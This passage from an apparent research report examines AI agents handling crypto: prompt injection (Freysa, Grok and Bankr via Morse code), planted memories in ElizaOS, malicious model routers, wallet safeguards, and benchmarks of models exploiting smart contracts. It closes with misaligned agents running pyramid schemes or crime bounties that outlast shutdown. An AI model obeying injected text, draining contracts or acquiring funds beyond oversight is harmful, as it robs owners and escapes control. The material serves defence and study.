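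Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000. Pash's version is more convincing because he had access to the logs, and a misplaced decimal point would be unlikely to produce the agent's exact balance. At the higher of the reported prices, 52,439 tokens were also worth about $440, well above the intended gift.

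The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. ForkLog puts them at about $250,000, and TodayOnChain's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Sends $442K to Beggar* at $441,788. Both figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but nobody could have sold so many at once at that price. The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes and raised only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Pash had also paid nothing for nearly all of the tokens.

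Reports agree that the price then rose but differ on how much. Pash writes that within an hour the token's total value had passed its earlier level. SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000, about 25 per cent more than at the time of the transfer. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives a rise of about 32 per cent, and TodayOnChain gives nearly 190 per cent, perhaps because they measured at different times. Publicity is the likely cause, and fees from the extra trading helped lift the wallet's balance above $300,000, a recovery that would not have happened if the agent had sent a stranger $440,000 in USDC instead.

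### Prompt injection

A language model can mistake text it reads for an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, either directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an invoice or a reply on X.

The Freysa contest of November 2024 was a public test of direct prompt injection. Its organisers instructed an AI agent never to release the money in its wallet, and people paid a fee for each message in which they tried to persuade it to do so. Most of each fee went into the prize. After 481 failed attempts, one entrant won about $47,000 with a message that described the function for approving outgoing transfers as the one for accepting incoming money, and then offered a contribution of $100. The agent called that function to accept the contribution, which paid out the whole prize. The organisers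 intended somebody to win, so this was not a theft, but it shows that a rule gives money little protection if it exists only in the prompt. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 482 succeeds is about 99 per cent.

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used the same weakness to take real funds. The service Bankr carries out crypto transactions requested in plain English and creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the attack from posts on X, though the attacker's message was no longer available. The attacker posted an instruction in Morse code. Grok translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's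 bot, and the bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. It sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

The attack worked because Bankr let a chatbot's public replies authorise payments. No key was stolen, and Grok only translated a message. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but that a rewrite had left out the rule. He also said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that the remaining 20 per cent was up for discussion with the DRB community. The recovery depended on the attacker being willing to return the money.

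### Planted memories

Many agents store past conversations to refer to later. An attacker who inserts a false record into that store doesn't need to be present for the theft, because a later user can trigger it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, using agents built with ElizaOS, the software behind ai16z.

Patlan and colleagues began with an ordinary prompt injection. They connected an agent to X and to a wallet, then replied to one of the agent's posts with a request to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real ether. ElizaOS hides private keys from the model, but the model could still make payments through the wallet software. The researchers then marked all text from X as untrusted data and instructed the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped the attack.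 The attack worked again when the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, because the record of that payment made the new request look normal.

ElizaOS kept the conversations of all users on all platforms in one database and included them in the model's later inputs. Researchers sent an agent a Discord message that contained a fake conversation history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user asked on X for a transfer of ether, the agent sent it to the researchers' address instead. Someone who breaks into the database can also write a fake history there directly.

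To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. One task was to check the price of ether and place an order that fitted the recent trend. They put the same malicious text either into data the agent retrieved or into a false summary of its past actions, and counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. They tested four models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Against the strongest model, malicious text in retrieved data almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time. The benchmark starts with the false memory already in place, so an attacker who first has to plant it would succeed less often.

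Defences written into the prompt worked much better against malicious text in retrieved data than against planted memories. One such defence told the agent to ask its owner before any financial transaction, but some planted memories in the benchmark contained false claims that the owner had already approved the action.

Additional training helped far more. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with examples of planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. The number of successful attacks fell from 103 out of 121 to 2. The model did what the owner wanted despite the attack in 85.1 per cent of cases, up from 44.6 per cent. But the tests used simple one-step tasks and attacks of the same general type as those in the training, so an attacker who invents a new type may do better.

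### Stolen keys and control panels

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55.5 ETH, worth roughly $100,000. A post on its X account said it had been "baited" into sending the money, which suggests a prompt injection. Its maintainer denied this. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the maintainer said an attacker had got into a secure dashboard and used it to queue two malicious replies. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* mentions both malicious prompting and the dashboard breach. Both accounts could be true if the agent acted on text the attacker had queued.

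The breach is the more credible root cause. A language model has no reliable record of why it did something, and this agent's posts also gave the loss as 30 ETH and later switched to promising better security after a server move. However, only the maintainer, who had reason to protect the agent's reputation, has given an account of the breach.

The cause of a second loss at Bankr is less clear. On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Grok incident, the company announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to repay the losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his account and suspected that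 the attacker had his private keys. QuillAudits (2026), a security firm, also classes the incident as a key theft and puts the loss at $170,000. Xian found $440,000 at three of the attacker's addresses, but some of that may have come from elsewhere. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device, which fits a key theft but would be sensible advice in either case.

An attacker can also steal funds through the connection between an agent and its model. Many developers send their requests through a router, a service that forwards them to one of several model providers and can read and change every request and response. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances, 2026) describes a University of California study of 428 routers, 400 of them free services from public community channels. Nine inserted malicious code into the commands that agents received.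 Seventeen accessed decoy passwords the researchers had planted, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet. Some malicious routers worked normally for 50 or more requests first, so a short trial would not have exposed them. Using a better model does not prevent these attacks, because a router can change the model's answers before they reach the agent. Established paid services may be much safer than this sample suggests.

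### Do newer models fall for fraud?

*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) introduces CAIA, a benchmark of crypto tasks in which some of the available information is misleading, and tests 17 models on it. The best result with tools was 67.4 per cent correct, against 80 per cent for people. Models tended to rely on web searches, where anyone can plant false information, even when they had specialised tools for reading the blockchain. The scores do not measure how much money the models would have lost, because a wrong answer in the test is not the same as a lost payment.

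More recent models resist crude tricks fairly well. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each operate a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored an invoice with a false payment address and an advertisement for a fake liquidity pool. But both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains) that appeared in their documentation. By its own report, Haiku also tried to hand over ownership of a contract and to claim free tokens from a contract designed to empty the wallet, but a safety filter in the surrounding software stopped it. Each model ran each task only once, so the test can show that such failures happen but not how often. The models also knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than usual.

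*ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on a wider range of fraudulent websites, most of them unrelated to blockchains. English-language sites deceived the agents 25 per cent of the time, and sites in other languages 15 to 22 per cent. The type of scam may explain the gap, since language itself does not seem to be the reason. A third of the English sites were investment scams, compared with 8 per cent of those in other European languages, so agents may be especially vulnerable to the fraud a trading agent is most likely to meet. The agents could see almost all the warning signs but named a specific one only 58 to 80 per cent of the time. Real-world results could be worse, because some agents suspected they were being tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about this in 70 per cent of its runs.

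### Spending caps

Since even good models sometimes fail, owners need limits that the model cannot change. The simplest is a cap on spending, which the wallet's provider or contract enforces. Suppose a wallet holds $100,000, the agent may spend $500 a day, and the owner discovers a theft after three days:

maximum loss = $500 × 3 = $1,500

The other $98,500 is safe, whether the agent made a mistake, was deceived or lost a key that is subject to the cap. But if the limit resets at midnight, a three-day period can span four calendar dates, and the loss can reach $2,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period avoids this. The wallet also needs a dollar price for every token, which is difficult for a new memecoin, and must count unlimited permissions toward the limit as well as payments.

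A spending cap may not stop a bad trade through an approved contract. Someone could create a worthless token, set up a pool for it on a well-known exchange and persuade the agent to buy it. The exchange is on the owner's approved list, and the wallet gets tokens in return for its dollars, so a cap that counts only payments to others would let the agent swap the entire $100,000. A cap that also counts trades limits the loss to $500 a day, but the agent then needs 20 days to move a tenth of the portfolio.

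A tight spending cap can cause a loss. The loan in the background section is 12,000 USDC against 10 ETH, with a liquidation level of 80 per cent. If ether falls to $1,400, the agent has to repay $800 to keep the loan safe. Under a $500 daily limit that takes two days, and the loan can be liquidated in the meantime. Owners can avoid this by exempting repayments of their own loans from the cap.

### Approved recipients and simulation

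A list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet, since the attacker's address would not have been on it. In the *Proof-Gated Signing* test, such a list blocked the fake-bridge deposit. A second language model approved an equivalent transaction when asked to review it. Bankr's documentation describes recipient lists, but an owner has to switch them on, and nobody may have been managing a wallet that the service created automatically.

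A list of approved recipients does not help if one of them turns out to be fraudulent, or if the attacker can edit the list. Payments to recipients already on the list go through without delay, but the owner has to approve each new one. An agent that finds a cheaper data seller at night cannot pay it until morning, and an agent like Lobstar Wilde, which habitually sent money to strangers, could not work with such a list at all.

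Simulating the transaction before signing would have shown that Lobstar Wilde was about to send 52 million tokens, and code that compared their value with the intended $310 could have blocked the transfer. Simulation would not have protected Grok's wallet, because the simulated payment would have matched the instruction exactly. Bridge transfers are also hard to check this way because the tokens should arrive on another blockchain, which the simulation may not cover. Simulation takes an agent little time, so there is rarely a reason to skip it except in races between bots.

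Some software instead scores the risk of proposed operations. *SoK*, a survey by Romandini and colleagues, describes a component of ElizaOS that rates operations by the token's performance and market conditions and blocks those with low scores. Such a score could catch a purchase of a dubious token but would not flag a transfer of ordinary ether to a thief.

### Co-signatures and delays

With a co-signature, the wallet pays only if a person also signs with a separate key. A thief with the agent's key cannot spend alone, and neither can a deceived agent. QuillAudits notes that Bankr and five other projects that lost money to stolen keys in May 2026 had neither this protection nor a delay. The wallet has to enforce the rule, because a false memory of approval can override a prompt that tells the agent to ask first.

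A person who co-signs must also understand what they are signing. If the attacker controls the software that generates the preview, it may show a harmless payment instead of the real one. The person may take seconds or a whole night to respond, so co-signing suits large withdrawals better than trades. Owners often require it only above a certain amount, but then they also need a daily cap, because an attacker could otherwise split one large payment into many small ones.

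A delayed transfer becomes public, then goes through after a fixed time unless the owner cancels it. The delay has to be longer than the owner takes to notice the transfer. A 24-hour delay would probably have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because people on X alerted Pash quickly, but it would not help the owner in the cap example, who notices only after three days. For trades, even an hour is usually too long, since the price will have moved. Delays work best for actions that are rarely urgent, such as raising the cap or adding a recipient, where they also stop an attacker from removing the other limits and emptying the wallet at once.

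None of these measures recovers lost money. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal called ARS that would make some losses recoverable. A service's fee would stay in escrow until the service delivered the work, and a provider whose agent handled customers' money would first have to deposit collateral. For riskier jobs, an underwriter could charge a premium and repay the customer if the agent failed. Setting that premium would require knowing how often agents fail and how much they lose, but so far only a few cases are public, and the figures for several of them conflict.

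## Can AI agents find and exploit flaws in smart contracts?

AI agents can also steal from smart contracts. A flaw in a contract lets whoever notices it take the money inside without stealing a key or deceiving anyone, and language models have become good at reading code. In simulations, strong models can repeat many of the thefts that people have carried out. It is less clear how much they could earn from contracts that nobody has robbed yet, or how much AI has contributed to real thefts.

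### Why contracts suit the test

Researchers can put a monetary value on a flaw in a smart contract because the contract holds the money, whereas they can only guess what a flaw in a web browser is worth to a criminal. The contract's compiled program is always on the ledger, and many developers also publish the source code. In a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues looked at 39,000 recently created tokens traded in September 2025 and found published source code for 23,500 of them.

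Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen block, let an agent send transactions to the copy and measure how much its balance grows. Nobody loses real money, and others can repeat the test because the same transactions always have the same effect. Stealing is easier on the copy in one respect, because nobody else is trading there. On a live chain, one of the copying bots described earlier might take the money first.

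Most of the flaws fall into a few types. Some contracts fail to check who is calling a function, so a stranger can use one meant for the owner. Others get the arithmetic wrong. A rounding error at Balancer, an exchange, let a thief take more than $120 million in November 2025. A contract may also pay out before it has updated its records, or rely on a price that a single large trade can move. These tests leave out attacks that use stolen keys or deceived employees, which an agent cannot reproduce on a copied chain.

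### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that thieves exploited on three blockchains between 2020 and 2025. The agent receives a contract's source code and balances, tools for writing and testing programs, and a million units of the chain's own currency. It has 60 minutes to find the flaw and write a program that increases its balance by at least 0.1 units. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and the best one counted.

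Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. But some of the real thefts from these contracts may have been in the models' training data, so Xiao and colleagues also looked separately at the 34 contracts robbed after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them. Taking the best result for each contract, these 19 flaws were worth $4.6 million.

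Two of the flaws made up 92 per cent of that sum, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts it was eligible for and making $3.7 million, but $3.5 million came from a single token called FPC. GPT-5 also exploited FPC but made only $1.12 million, because it emptied fewer of the affected pools. The dollar figure thus captures a difference in skill that a count of successes would miss, but it also depends heavily on which contracts are in the sample. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the complexity of a contract's code and the size of the theft, and concluded that the amount stolen depends mainly on how much money the contract holds.

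### Searching where nobody knows of a flaw

Every contract in a benchmark is known to have a flaw, but a thief searching contracts on the open market also has to pay for searches that find nothing. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues in October 2025 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 contracts without known flaws. The contracts were for recently created tokens on Binance Smart Chain, with published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476.

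revenue per contract = $3,694 / 2,849 ≈ $1.30

cost per contract = $3,476 / 2,849 ≈ $1.22

The profit was $218 in total, or about 8 cents per contract. A person's time to set up and supervise the search would have cost more.

Because the search found only two flaws, even the $218 profit depended heavily on luck. If flaws turn up at random and a search of this size finds two on average, about 41 per cent of such searches will find one or none. A search that found one flaw of average value would have lost about $1,630.

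Timing mattered too. One of the contracts had a function that was supposed to calculate a holder's rewards but also credited them to whoever called it. This flaw was worth about $2,500 in October and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the pools held more money. The other contract let anyone claim trading fees if the token's creator had not named a recipient. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

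Xiao and colleagues expect searches to become cheaper. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by about two-thirds. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, it would be about $1,200, and one average find would pay for it. But they measured that reduction on successful exploits, and most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. A better model might give up on those sooner or spend longer looking. Thieves can save money more reliably by skipping contracts that are unlikely to be worth robbing.

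### Who gains more from a scan?

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculated when such searches are profitable for attackers and for defenders. Their system, A1, gives a language model tools for reading a contract and its state, runs the attack program the model writes, and returns any errors. The model gets five attempts. On a contract that let anyone take over the administrator's role, A1 failed twice, once because it lacked a permission and once because there was no market for the tokens it had obtained. It used the error messages to find a third approach, which earned 2.36 ETH.

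A1 used six models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed, and at least one model succeeded on 26 of them. Of 27 contracts from the VERITE benchmark, A1 succeeded on 17 (63 per cent), while ItyFuzz, an older tool that automatically tries huge numbers of inputs, succeeded on 10. The most expensive model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54 per cent of its runs, at an average cost of $3.59 per run. The cheapest models succeeded in 15 to 18 per cent of their runs, at a few cents per run.

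The exploits were worth $9.33 million in total, and $8.59 million of that came from a single contract, Uranium. To test whether the models were remembering known flaws, Gervais and Zhou deleted all the functions from eight contracts and asked the models to name the flaws anyway. Three models confidently named Uranium's flaw without the code, including both models that had exploited it. The models could no longer name most of the other flaws, so memory probably explains few of the successful exploits, though it may account for most of the total value.

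Suppose an attacker and a defender scan every new contract with equally good tools, and each is first to find a flaw half the time. An attacker who finds it first takes everything the flaw is worth, while a defender who finds it first reports it and receives a bounty, a reward that projects pay for such reports.

attacker's expected profit per scan = ρV/2 − c

defender's expected profit per scan = ρbV/2 − c

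Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is what the flaw is worth, c is the cost of a scan, and b is the bounty as a share of V. Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, that a scan costs $3 and that the bounty is 10 per cent. The attacker then breaks even when

V = 2c/ρ = 2 × $3 / 0.001 = $6,000

and the defender when V is $60,000. The attacker can also reinvest more. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 further scans, and a $10,000 bounty for about 3,300.

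These formulas assume that somebody always finds the flaw. If each side's scan succeeds only 54 per cent of the time, as o3-pro's did, and the two sides' failures are independent, the attacker's break-even value rises to about $7,600, and the defender's is still ten times as high.

Competition would also have made the search by Xiao and colleagues unprofitable. With one equally good rival, GPT-5 could have expected to keep half of the $3,694, or $1,847, but the search cost $3,476. A bounty hunter in the same position would have earned about $185.

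But the tenfold gap applies to outsiders who work for bounties. A contract's owner could lose all the money in it and only has to scan one contract. If a contract will hold $1 million and has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a $3 scan that catches the flaw half the time prevents an expected loss of $500. Attackers therefore have the advantage mainly where owners don't scan or can't be found. Xiao and colleagues tried to reach the developers of two flawed contracts, but got no reply from the first contract's developers and found no way to contact the second's.

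An agent's chance of beating a thief to an exploit also depends on how soon it starts. Gervais and Zhou could date the origin of the flaw in 19 of the thefts, and half of these flaws had existed for more than 24 days before anyone used them. They estimate that o3-pro would have had a working exploit before the real thief 46.5 per cent of the time if it had started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27 per cent if it had started a day later, and 21 per cent after a week. The paper's abstract gives a steeper drop, from 86–89 per cent to 6–21 per cent, but the higher range covers only whether the model finishes in time, while the lower one also includes whether it succeeds.

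### Can the haul double every three weeks?

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers updated SCONE-bench, using 12 thefts reported after 1 January that year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next best model took about $20 million. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release partly because of such abilities. The paper also reports that the amount taken by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. For earlier models it gives a doubling time of 1.1 months, although the original study gave 1.3.

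If a haul of $35 million kept doubling every 0.7 months, in a little over eight months it would exceed all the money in DeFi, which Gervais and Zhou put at $111 billion. Cheng and colleagues expect the doubling to level off. It must level off on these 12 contracts, because once a model has exploited all of them, it can only improve by draining each one more completely.

The past rate is also doubtful, because a single large contract can distort the trend. One of the 12 contracts belonged to Truebit, which lost $26.2 million in the real theft, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited it. Suppose 11 contracts hold $1 million in total and a twelfth holds $26 million. A model that exploits the 11 takes $1 million, and a slightly better one that exploits all 12 takes $27 million. One more success increases the total 27-fold, or nearly five doublings.

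The results also depend partly on how well an agent can drain a contract. Opus 4.7 made at most about $20 million in total, so it must have taken less from Truebit than the real thief did.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the uncertainty range around their trend by resampling the models' results. The range shows how much the trend depends on which models they included. It leaves out the effect of choosing a different set of 12 contracts, which is probably the larger uncertainty.

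Success rates give a steadier picture of progress than dollar totals. In the first SCONE-bench study, the share of later thefts that models could repeat rose 28-fold in a year, from 2 to 56 per cent, while the amount taken rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Both measures show very fast progress, but a forecast based on dollars will depend on a few rich contracts.

### Why other tests give different results

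OpenAI and the crypto investor Paradigm released a rival benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It draws on audits, in which specialists inspect code before or shortly after release, so it includes flaws that nobody ever exploited. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 flaws from 40 audits, and an exploit score of 71.0 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex, against 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Early reports give slightly different figures. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports 120 flaws and a best exploit score of 72 per cent, and says the best models repaired 41.5 per cent of the flaws and detected 45.6 per cent.

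The agents scored higher on exploiting contracts than on finding their flaws, even though an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it. One reason is that the exploit test uses only a selected subset of the flaws. Another is that an attacker needs only one flaw and can tell from the balance whether the attack worked, while an auditor is supposed to find every flaw. OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stop after finding the first.

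OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits, reviewed part of EVMbench and judged that at least four of the serious contract flaws it lists could not be exploited. Two of them, for example, require numbers to wrap around when they pass their limits, but the version of the programming language the contracts use cancels the transaction instead. Four mistakes in 120 can change a detection score by about 3 points at most, which is enough to reorder closely matched models but not to change the general result. OpenZeppelin's other objection, that the published audits may have been in the models' training data, is more serious.

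*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, detected 13 of the 20 flaws for which its answers could be graded. Five agents then tried to carry out a profitable theft from each of the 22 contracts, with six hours per attempt, and all 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of their time reading code and checking balances, gave up after several failed transactions, or could not combine the loans, permissions and trades that an attack required.

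Peng and colleagues conclude that exploiting a flaw can be harder than finding it. Yet Opus 4.5, an older model, exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. The setup may explain the difference. SCONE-bench gave each model eight attempts, a large starting balance and a summary of the contract's state, while the agents in Peng's study had to fetch that information and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The two studies also used different contracts. A criminal with good tools could give an agent the same help that SCONE-bench does, so the 110 failures are better evidence about off-the-shelf agents than about what a determined attacker could do with them. One of the study's authors works for BlockSec, which sells security services and benefits if human auditors remain necessary.

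*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 541 real thefts on nine blockchains, and its results fall in between. The best scores were 43.7 per cent for exploiting flaws, 37.5 per cent for detecting them and 23.4 per cent for repairing them. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, took $57.4 million from 200 contracts at a cost of $2.39 per contract, or $478 in total. As in the main SCONE-bench test, every contract had a flaw, so these figures don't show how much an agent would profit if it had to search for flawed contracts first.

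| Test | Contracts or flaws | Best exploit result for one model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 36 robbed contracts | o3-pro: 23 in two runs each |
| SCONE-bench, later thefts | 20 for the best model | Opus 4.5: 13 in eight attempts each |
| EVMbench | Selected audit findings | GPT-5.3-Codex: 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 recent thefts | None, in 110 attempts by five agents |
| SCONE-bench update | 12 recent thefts | Mythos Preview: all 12 in eight attempts each |
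| CyberChainBench | 200 robbed contracts | 43.7% |

The newest models in these tests came out in the first half of 2026, so the scores may understate what the strongest models can do now.

### Thefts in 2026

Crypto hacks were more frequent in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year. Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026) cites the security firm Blockaid, which counted 212 incidents and about $1.1 billion in losses across crypto. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) gives estimates of $972 million in 207 hacks from Immunefi, which runs bug bounties, and $935.3 million in 87 DeFi hacks from QuillAudits. It also reports that DeFi losses were 74 per cent below their 2022 peak.

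Blockaid counted 3.4 times as many thefts in six months as in the whole of 2025. The four largest made up 64 per cent of the losses, and the rest averaged about $1.7 million. One would expect a wave of smaller thefts if AI had made it cheap to search for flaws. But Blockaid may also have become better at noticing thefts, and many of them did not involve flawed contracts. On Solana, for instance, Blockaid found that attackers targeted the systems that sign transactions, not the contracts' code. One can learn little about thefts of that kind from the benchmarks.

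The most prominent claim of AI use concerns two thefts in April 2026 that together took almost $600 million. The blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs said that the attackers, who many believe have links to North Korea, appear to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) attributes the suspicion to a leap in sophistication. That is weak evidence, because skilled people can also carry out sophisticated attacks. For example, thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, when models could repeat very few of the thefts in SCONE-bench. The blockchain records only transactions, but a model provider's logs or a suspect's computer could show whether the attackers used AI.

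Chainalysis, another tracing company, has drawn attention to contracts whose developers never published the source code. Thieves took $36.7 million from four of them. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* reports that the attackers worked from the compiled program on the ledger, which free tools can turn back into readable code. A language model can then search that code for flaws much faster than a person. The attackers may therefore have used AI, but people could already do this work by hand, so the thefts don't show that they did. Chainalysis says thieves took more than $1 billion from DeFi over the same six months, so the $36.7 million is less than 4 per cent of the total.

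AI may be helping thieves more in ways other than finding flaws in smart contracts. In an article published by the crypto exchange LCX, a specialist named Newson points to AI that impersonates support staff and people on video calls. An attacker who obtains a key this way doesn't need a flaw in the code.

AI companies can refuse or block customers who ask for help with a theft, but they have no control over models that people can download and run themselves. Chainalysis found that criminals hid instructions for malicious software on blockchains about 11 times a day in 2026, The Straits Times reports in *AI fuels 440% surge in hackers using blockchains in attacks*. The rate was twice a day before powerful downloadable Chinese models appeared in mid-2025. Here too, the evidence linking the increase to AI is largely its timing.

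### Scanning as a defence

A developer can run the same agents on a contract before putting any money into it. In the study by Peng and colleagues, all or nearly all of the agents detected the flaws behind six of the 22 real thefts. Based on the costs in the other tests, a scan costing a few dollars would probably have given the owners enough warning to prevent those six thefts.

A clean scan is much weaker evidence that a contract is safe. The best agent in that study found 47.5 per cent of EVMbench's flaws, and the audited projects averaged three serious flaws each. If the agent had an independent 47.5 per cent chance of finding each flaw, it would find all three in a project only about 11 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 also declared part of one project's signature system secure when that part contained a serious flaw.

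An attacker who uses the same model as the defender will tend to miss the same flaws, which gives the defender some protection. But the attacker can make more attempts or wait for a better model. A contract may hold money for years, and if its code cannot be changed, it has to withstand attacks that use any model released in that time.

Scans also raise false alarms, which most benchmarks don't count. If an agent wrongly reported a flaw in 1 per cent of sound contracts, the search of 2,849 contracts would have produced about 28 false reports alongside the two real ones. A1 and SCONE-bench avoid false alarms by accepting a flaw only if an attack on a copy of the blockchain makes a profit. The same check would suit auditors, although it misses flaws that let someone freeze or destroy money without gaining any.

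Evidence conflicts on how well agents can repair flaws. Repair was the hardest task in CyberChainBench. In EVMbench, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2 per cent of flaws when told which mechanism was broken, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault. A person who knows what the contract is supposed to do can supply that kind of hint. Peng and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way, with agents searching large amounts of code for common mistakes and people handling flaws specific to a project.

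Ethereum's developers use scanning agents too, and outside researchers can send what they find to bug-bounty platforms. One platform, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026. The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of real flaws, since an agent can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 6,100 reports would take more than 2,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about a dozen people. Immunefi's chief executive has spoken of a "vulnerability apocalypse" brought on by AI models. Platforms could ask for a working attack on a copy of the blockchain with every report, so that software could reject most of the false ones before a person reads them.

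Larger bounties would draw more people to the defenders' side. Under Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, raising the bounty from 10 to 50 per cent of a flaw's value would lower the flaw value at which a defender breaks even from $60,000 to $12,000. A project would then have to pay $500,000 to learn of a flaw that threatened $1 million. That is less than the theft would cost, but far more than the cost of scanning the contract before launch.

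## Could an AI agent with its own funds become impossible to stop?

An AI agent with its own money still runs on a computer that somebody can switch off, but its past payments and published contracts are much harder to undo. Marino and Juels argue that this makes an agent with crypto dangerous in ways that an agent with a bank account is not. Allen and colleagues also consider whether the agent itself could be beyond anyone's control.

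### Three routes to harm

Marino and Juels base their argument on four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government has to approve a transaction, so none can easily block it.
- Immutability: nobody can reverse a completed transaction or, in most cases, change the code of a published contract.
- Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses instead of names.
- Trustless transactions: a contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions, so the parties don't have to trust each other.

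Human criminals already benefit from all four. Marino and Juels are concerned about what happens when the user is an agent that makes mistakes, works for a criminal or is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its developers intended. An agent can be misaligned without having a sinister goal. If it is told to maximise a number, it may take a harmful shortcut, and it may try to acquire money along the way because money helps with nearly any goal.

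In their example, a person tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Suppose each member pays in 1 ETH, the agent takes a tenth, and the contract uses the rest to pay members 2 ETH each in the order they joined. After 100 people have joined, the agent has 10 ETH, the first 45 members have doubled their money, and the other 55 will lose their deposits unless more people join.

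Marino and Juels describe three ways such a scheme could do unusual damage. One is "autonomy", meaning that nobody can halt or reverse the harm. Once the contract is on the blockchain, it needs nothing from the agent, so it can keep taking deposits after the owner shuts the agent down. Another is "anonymity", meaning that investigators can see the contract's address but not which agent published it, so they don't know what to shut down or how many similar schemes the agent runs. An agent that raises money through ordinary trading might not attract attention at all.

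"Automaticity" means that guaranteed payment helps an agent recruit people who would never trust it or who don't know it is a program. In the example, the agent bets on prediction markets that certain politicians will die, then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them, and this offer could also outlast the agent.

### Rogue smart contracts

A contract that pays for a crime has to establish that the crime happened and who did it, but it cannot read the news itself. Allen and colleagues explain how a language model could do this for the contract, using the example of a bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument. The culprit first picks a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon, and sends the contract a scrambled version that hides the detail but prevents the culprit from changing it later. After the culprit has flown a red balloon from the monument and the press has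 reported it, the culprit reveals the detail. The contract then queries a language model, through an oracle, about whether a red balloon appears in the news reports, and pays if the answer is yes. Only the culprit could have known the detail in advance, so neither side has to identify itself.

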